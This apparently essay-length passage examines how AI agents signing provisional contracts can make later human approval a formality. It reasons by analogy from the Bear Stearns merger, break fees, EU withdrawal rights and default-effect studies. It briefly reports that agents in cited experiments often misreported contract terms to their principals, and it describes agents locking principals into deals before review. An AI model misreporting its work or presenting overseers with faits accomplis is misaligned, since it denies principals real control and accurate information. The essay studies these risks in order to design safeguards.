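| Guarantee of trades after a "no" vote | One year | 120 days |
| Shares JPMorgan could buy from the company | 19.9%, at $2 each | 39.5%, at $10 each |
| Guarantee of Bear Stearns's loans from the New York Fed | No | Yes |

The extra $8 a share was worth about $1.2 billion to the existing shareholders. *Anatomy of a Merger* suggests that the terms of the guarantee gave the board much of its bargaining power, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the New York Fed was also pressing JPMorgan to guarantee more, and Bear Stearns was again preparing for bankruptcy that weekend.

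JPMorgan bought about 10% more of the shares on the open market, which brought its stake to nearly half by the vote on 29 May. The merger passed with 71% of all shares. Without the 39.5% block, it would have passed with 52% of the remaining shares. Without any of JPMorgan's shares, it would have failed with 42.7% of the rest.

However, unvoted shares counted as votes against. If JPMorgan voted all its shares, about 61% of the other votes cast were in favour. So the other shareholders may well have wanted the deal, but JPMorgan had arranged things so that their opposition was unlikely to stop it.

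Kahan and Rock (2009) argue in *How to Prevent Hard Cases from Making Bad Law* that the new terms made the shareholders' approval rights "entirely illusory" and were probably invalid under the law of Delaware, where Bear Stearns was incorporated. The Delaware court avoided the question by putting its case on hold in favour of the one in New York. Cahn dismissed the New York claims, holding that the directors had made a protected business decision to save some value for shareholders and avoid an uncertain bankruptcy.

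Shareholders could refuse the first deal at JPMorgan's expense. They received five times as much under the second deal but had far less power to refuse it.

### What a takeover charges for changing course

In an ordinary takeover, a company that drops the agreed deal for a better one usually owes the first bidder a break fee. The investment bank Houlihan Lokey's *2024 Transaction Termination Fee Study* (2025) covers 123 American deals announced in 2024 and puts the median fee at 2.6% of the deal's value. Fees ranged from 0.2% to 6%, and courts have expressed concern about those above roughly 3%.

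A company generally owes the fee if it switches to another buyer, but not if its shareholders simply reject the deal. On Houlihan Lokey's list of common triggers, the company owes the fee after a shareholder vote against the deal only if a rival bid had already appeared and led to a deal, typically within six to twelve months. This is a sensible model for AI agents. The kitchen firm could charge more if the homeowner cancels and hires a competitor than if the homeowner decides against a new kitchen, though it might never find out which had happened.

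British rules are stricter. The Takeover Panel's *Practice Statement No 29* (2015) explains that since 2011 the rules have barred target companies from agreeing to most such protections. Bidders had come to insist on them, which could put off rivals or lead them to offer less. Where the Panel allows an exception, the fee normally can't exceed 1% of the company's value, and the company pays only if a takeover goes through.

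A bidder can still promise to pay the target if the bidder's own shareholders or a regulator refuse. These "reverse" fees appeared in 69% of the American deals, with a median of 3.8%. WillScot, which rents out portable offices, had to pay the agreed $180 million when its $3.9 billion purchase of McGrath RentCorp failed to get regulatory approval. A buyer whose manager needs a week to approve a contract could similarly promise the seller a fixed sum if the manager refuses.

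Some fees rise with time. Eleven of the deals let the target look for better offers for a limited period after signing. The median fee was 1.3% for leaving during that period and 2.7% afterwards. A kitchen contract could likewise set a low charge for the first day, when little work has been done, and a higher one later.

The people who set these fees don't always represent those who pay them. *Merger Remedies Unbound* (2025) warns that managers can use inflated termination fees to put their own interests ahead of shareholders', and that the fees can also harm rival bidders and consumers. An AI agent could have the same conflict if its provider earns a commission on completed deals, because a high charge for refusing makes completion more likely. The principal should therefore set the maximum charge before the agent negotiates.

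### Fourteen days to change your mind

Many governments require sellers to let consumers back out of a purchase. Under the European Union's Consumer Rights Directive of 2011, people who buy online, by phone or on the doorstep generally have 14 days to withdraw without giving a reason. The seller can't charge a fee for this, so it has to recover the cost through its prices.

The directive also limits what the seller can lose. Buyers can't return goods made to their specifications, such as kitchen units cut to fit one room. A buyer who asks for a service to start within the 14 days and then withdraws pays for the part already provided. These rules would greatly help the fitter, but a homeowner who discovered the pipe on day three would be left with units that fit nowhere else. An agent that ordered the units on the first evening could therefore take away most of the value of the 14 days.

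If the seller of a service doesn't tell the buyer about the right to withdraw, and the buyer then withdraws, the seller can't charge for work it has already done. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a customer who withdrew after a firm had finished rewiring their house owed nothing for the work, because the firm hadn't told them about the right. This rule gives sellers a strong reason to disclose the right, but an AI agent that leaves one paragraph out of a contract could cost a small firm the whole price of a job.

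American consumers have three business days to cancel many doorstep sales. For a 2014 article, the law professor Jeff Sovern surveyed businesses subject to such rules and found that customers rarely cancelled. Most may have been happy with what they bought, but some may not have known about the right or may have noticed a problem too late.

### Why people keep what has already started

Economists and psychologists also offer another explanation: people tend to stay with whatever is already in place. William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser named this tendency in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* (1988). They gave students questionnaires about decisions such as how to invest an inheritance. Some versions presented all the options neutrally, while others said the money was already in one of them. Students chose an option more often when it was the existing one, and this effect grew with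 the number of alternatives.

A 2021 replication by Xiao and colleagues, with 311 participants, found strong support for the bias in three of the four scenarios it repeated, but did not find it in the fourth, about the colour of a car.

The closest evidence on approvals comes from research on defaults, the outcomes that apply when people do nothing. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 studies with 73,675 participants. On average, making an option the default raised its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations. If half of all principals would approve a contract that otherwise lapses, an effect of that size would lead about three-quarters to keep one that continues unless they object.

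The effect varied widely across the studies. Several found no significant effect, and two found an effect in the opposite direction. Defaults worked better when people took them as a recommendation or as the existing state of affairs. A contract that an agent has chosen and already started is both, so I expect the effect on late approval to be at least as large as the average effect.

The average is probably too high, though, because studies that find an effect are more likely to be published. Mertens and colleagues (2022) combined over 200 studies of "nudges", a group of techniques that includes defaults, and found an average effect of 0.43. When Maier and colleagues corrected the same data for publication bias later that year, the average fell to 0.04. Many of those nudges were weaker techniques such as reminders, so the correction doesn't mean that defaults do nothing, but it is a good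 reason to treat 0.68 as an upper estimate.

Even so, the effect could matter in the kitchen example, where the right to cancel was worth its $5 fee only if the homeowner caught more than about 19% of bad deals. Suppose the homeowner would refuse half of the bad deals if silence ended them. If silence let them continue instead, an effect of 0.68 would mean the homeowner refused only about 23%, and the right to cancel would be worth only about a dollar more than making deals binding at once. With an effect of 0.2, the homeowner would refuse about 41%, and the right would be worth about $6 more.

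Some reluctance to back out is reasonable rather than biased. If a homeowner keeps a slightly disappointing kitchen to avoid another week without a sink, the review hasn't failed. Inattention is a bigger problem. Greenwood and Stern's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* points out that many people barely skim terms of service before agreeing to them, and for the same reason it questions how much protection human oversight of AI agents gives.

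### How often people have refused

States sometimes refuse treaties that they are already applying, though there doesn't seem to be a full count of how often. In November 2009 the EU and the United States signed an interim agreement that gave American investigators access to data on European bank transfers. It applied provisionally from 1 February 2010. Ten days later the European Parliament rejected it by 378 votes to 196, which ended it. That July, Parliament approved a new agreement, under which the EU's police agency checks each American request.

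In December 2011 Parliament again refused its consent, by 326 votes to 296, this time to a one-year extension of an earlier fishing deal with Morocco. EU boats, mostly Spanish, had been fishing in Moroccan waters under the extension since February, and Morocco told them to leave by midnight.

Other refusals changed less. Dutch voters rejected the EU's agreement with Ukraine in an advisory referendum in April 2016, three months after its trade terms took effect. EU leaders added a decision clarifying that the agreement didn't promise Ukraine EU membership or military help, and the Netherlands ratified the agreement in 2017. The votes in Cyprus and France against the EU's agreement with Canada have had no effect on trade.

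Both agreements that Parliament refused needed its consent, so no government could set the vote aside. Refusing also meant giving up relatively little, because the first agreement had run for only ten days and the second had only about ten weeks left. Fishing crews did lose their grounds overnight, though, and EU boats couldn't return for almost three years. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, but they fit the idea that people refuse more readily before much depends on the deal.

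Shareholders rarely reject a takeover. Of the 254 American takeovers announced in 2023 and 2024 that Houlihan Lokey examined, six had collapsed by the time of its reports, three of them because shareholders opposed the deal. More of the 2024 deals may have collapsed since, because many were still pending.

A low refusal rate could mean that approval is a formality, or that boards avoid signing deals they expect shareholders to reject. The threat of refusal can improve a deal even if no one refuses. A principal has to look at the terms of the arrangement to find out whether a late approval is still a choice.

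### Terms that keep refusal possible

The agents should agree on a maximum cancellation payment before any work starts. That amount determines which mistakes the review can correct, because a homeowner who must pay $40 to cancel will sensibly keep any deal that loses less than $40.

Borrowing a percentage from takeovers can easily set the fee too high. A 2.6% fee on the $9,000 kitchen would be $234, so a homeowner who cancelled to avoid a $300 loss would be only $66 better off. The fee should therefore be small compared with the loss the review is meant to prevent, not just compared with the price.

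The principal also needs someone other than the negotiating agent to report on how the deal is going. Agents in the PRESENT experiments often misreported terms even before any work had begun. Once work begins, an agent would also be reporting on its own results.

American courts expect principals to know what they're ratifying. The Ninth Circuit's *4.7 Ratification*, a model jury instruction, requires a "conscious and affirmative decision" made with full knowledge of the relevant events. In a Colorado case that DeMott describes, a lawyer settled a client's injury claim for $25,000 without permission and stole the money. The client then recovered $25,000 from a fund that compensates victims of dishonest lawyers. The appeals court held that taking this money didn't clearly amount to approving the settlement, because nothing in the paperwork said it would.

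Paying for a second opinion isn't enough if the adviser has a stake in the deal or too little time. Lazard helped Bear Stearns look for buyers and also gave the formal opinion that the $2 price was fair. *Anatomy of a Merger* criticises the opinion for assuming that shareholders would get nothing in a bankruptcy without valuing that alternative, though it adds that no bank could have done much better in the time. For AI agents, a cheap substitute would be a separate model from another provider that reads the contract and delivery records directly, then shows the principal what refusing would cost that day.

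Spending that makes sense only if the principal approves, including the principal's own, should wait for that approval. Suppose the cable maker's purchasing agent starts a provisional copper contract, and its sales agent, seeing the copper in the company's records, promises cable to three customers. By the time the manager reviews the copper contract, refusing it would also mean breaking the company's contracts with those three customers. The company could prevent this by marking the copper as provisional in its records and barring its other agents from relying on it.

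The other side also shouldn't gain influence over the decision while approval is pending. JPMorgan's 39.5% block became part of the deal in March and voted on the merger in May. With AI agents, an equivalent would be a supplier taking over the software the manager uses to compare suppliers, under a contract the manager hasn't yet approved.

Finally, refusing has to work in practice. Since June 2026, EU law has required businesses that sell through websites or apps to provide a clearly labelled online function for withdrawing from a contract. An agent's principal should have a similar function that also stops the work and payments.

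Even with these terms, some principals will approve a bad deal because stopping it would cost more. Their approval shouldn't excuse the agent. Under American law, if an agent lends out the principal's money without authority and the borrower goes bankrupt, the principal can try to recover the money from the borrower's estate without giving up any claim against the agent. Similarly, a firm that keeps a bad copper contract to avoid a cancellation fee could reserve its claim against the company that supplied its agent.

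A firm with many contracts can also test a reviewer by mixing, say, 20 made-up bad contracts, each apparently already under way, in with the real ones and counting how many the reviewer refuses. The reviewer should know that such tests happen, but not which contracts are fake. If the reviewer refused only two or three of the 20, then with the kitchen numbers the firm would probably do better to let its agents make binding agreements immediately and save the cancellation fee. If the reviewer refused 15, the firm could check whether the cancellations went through.
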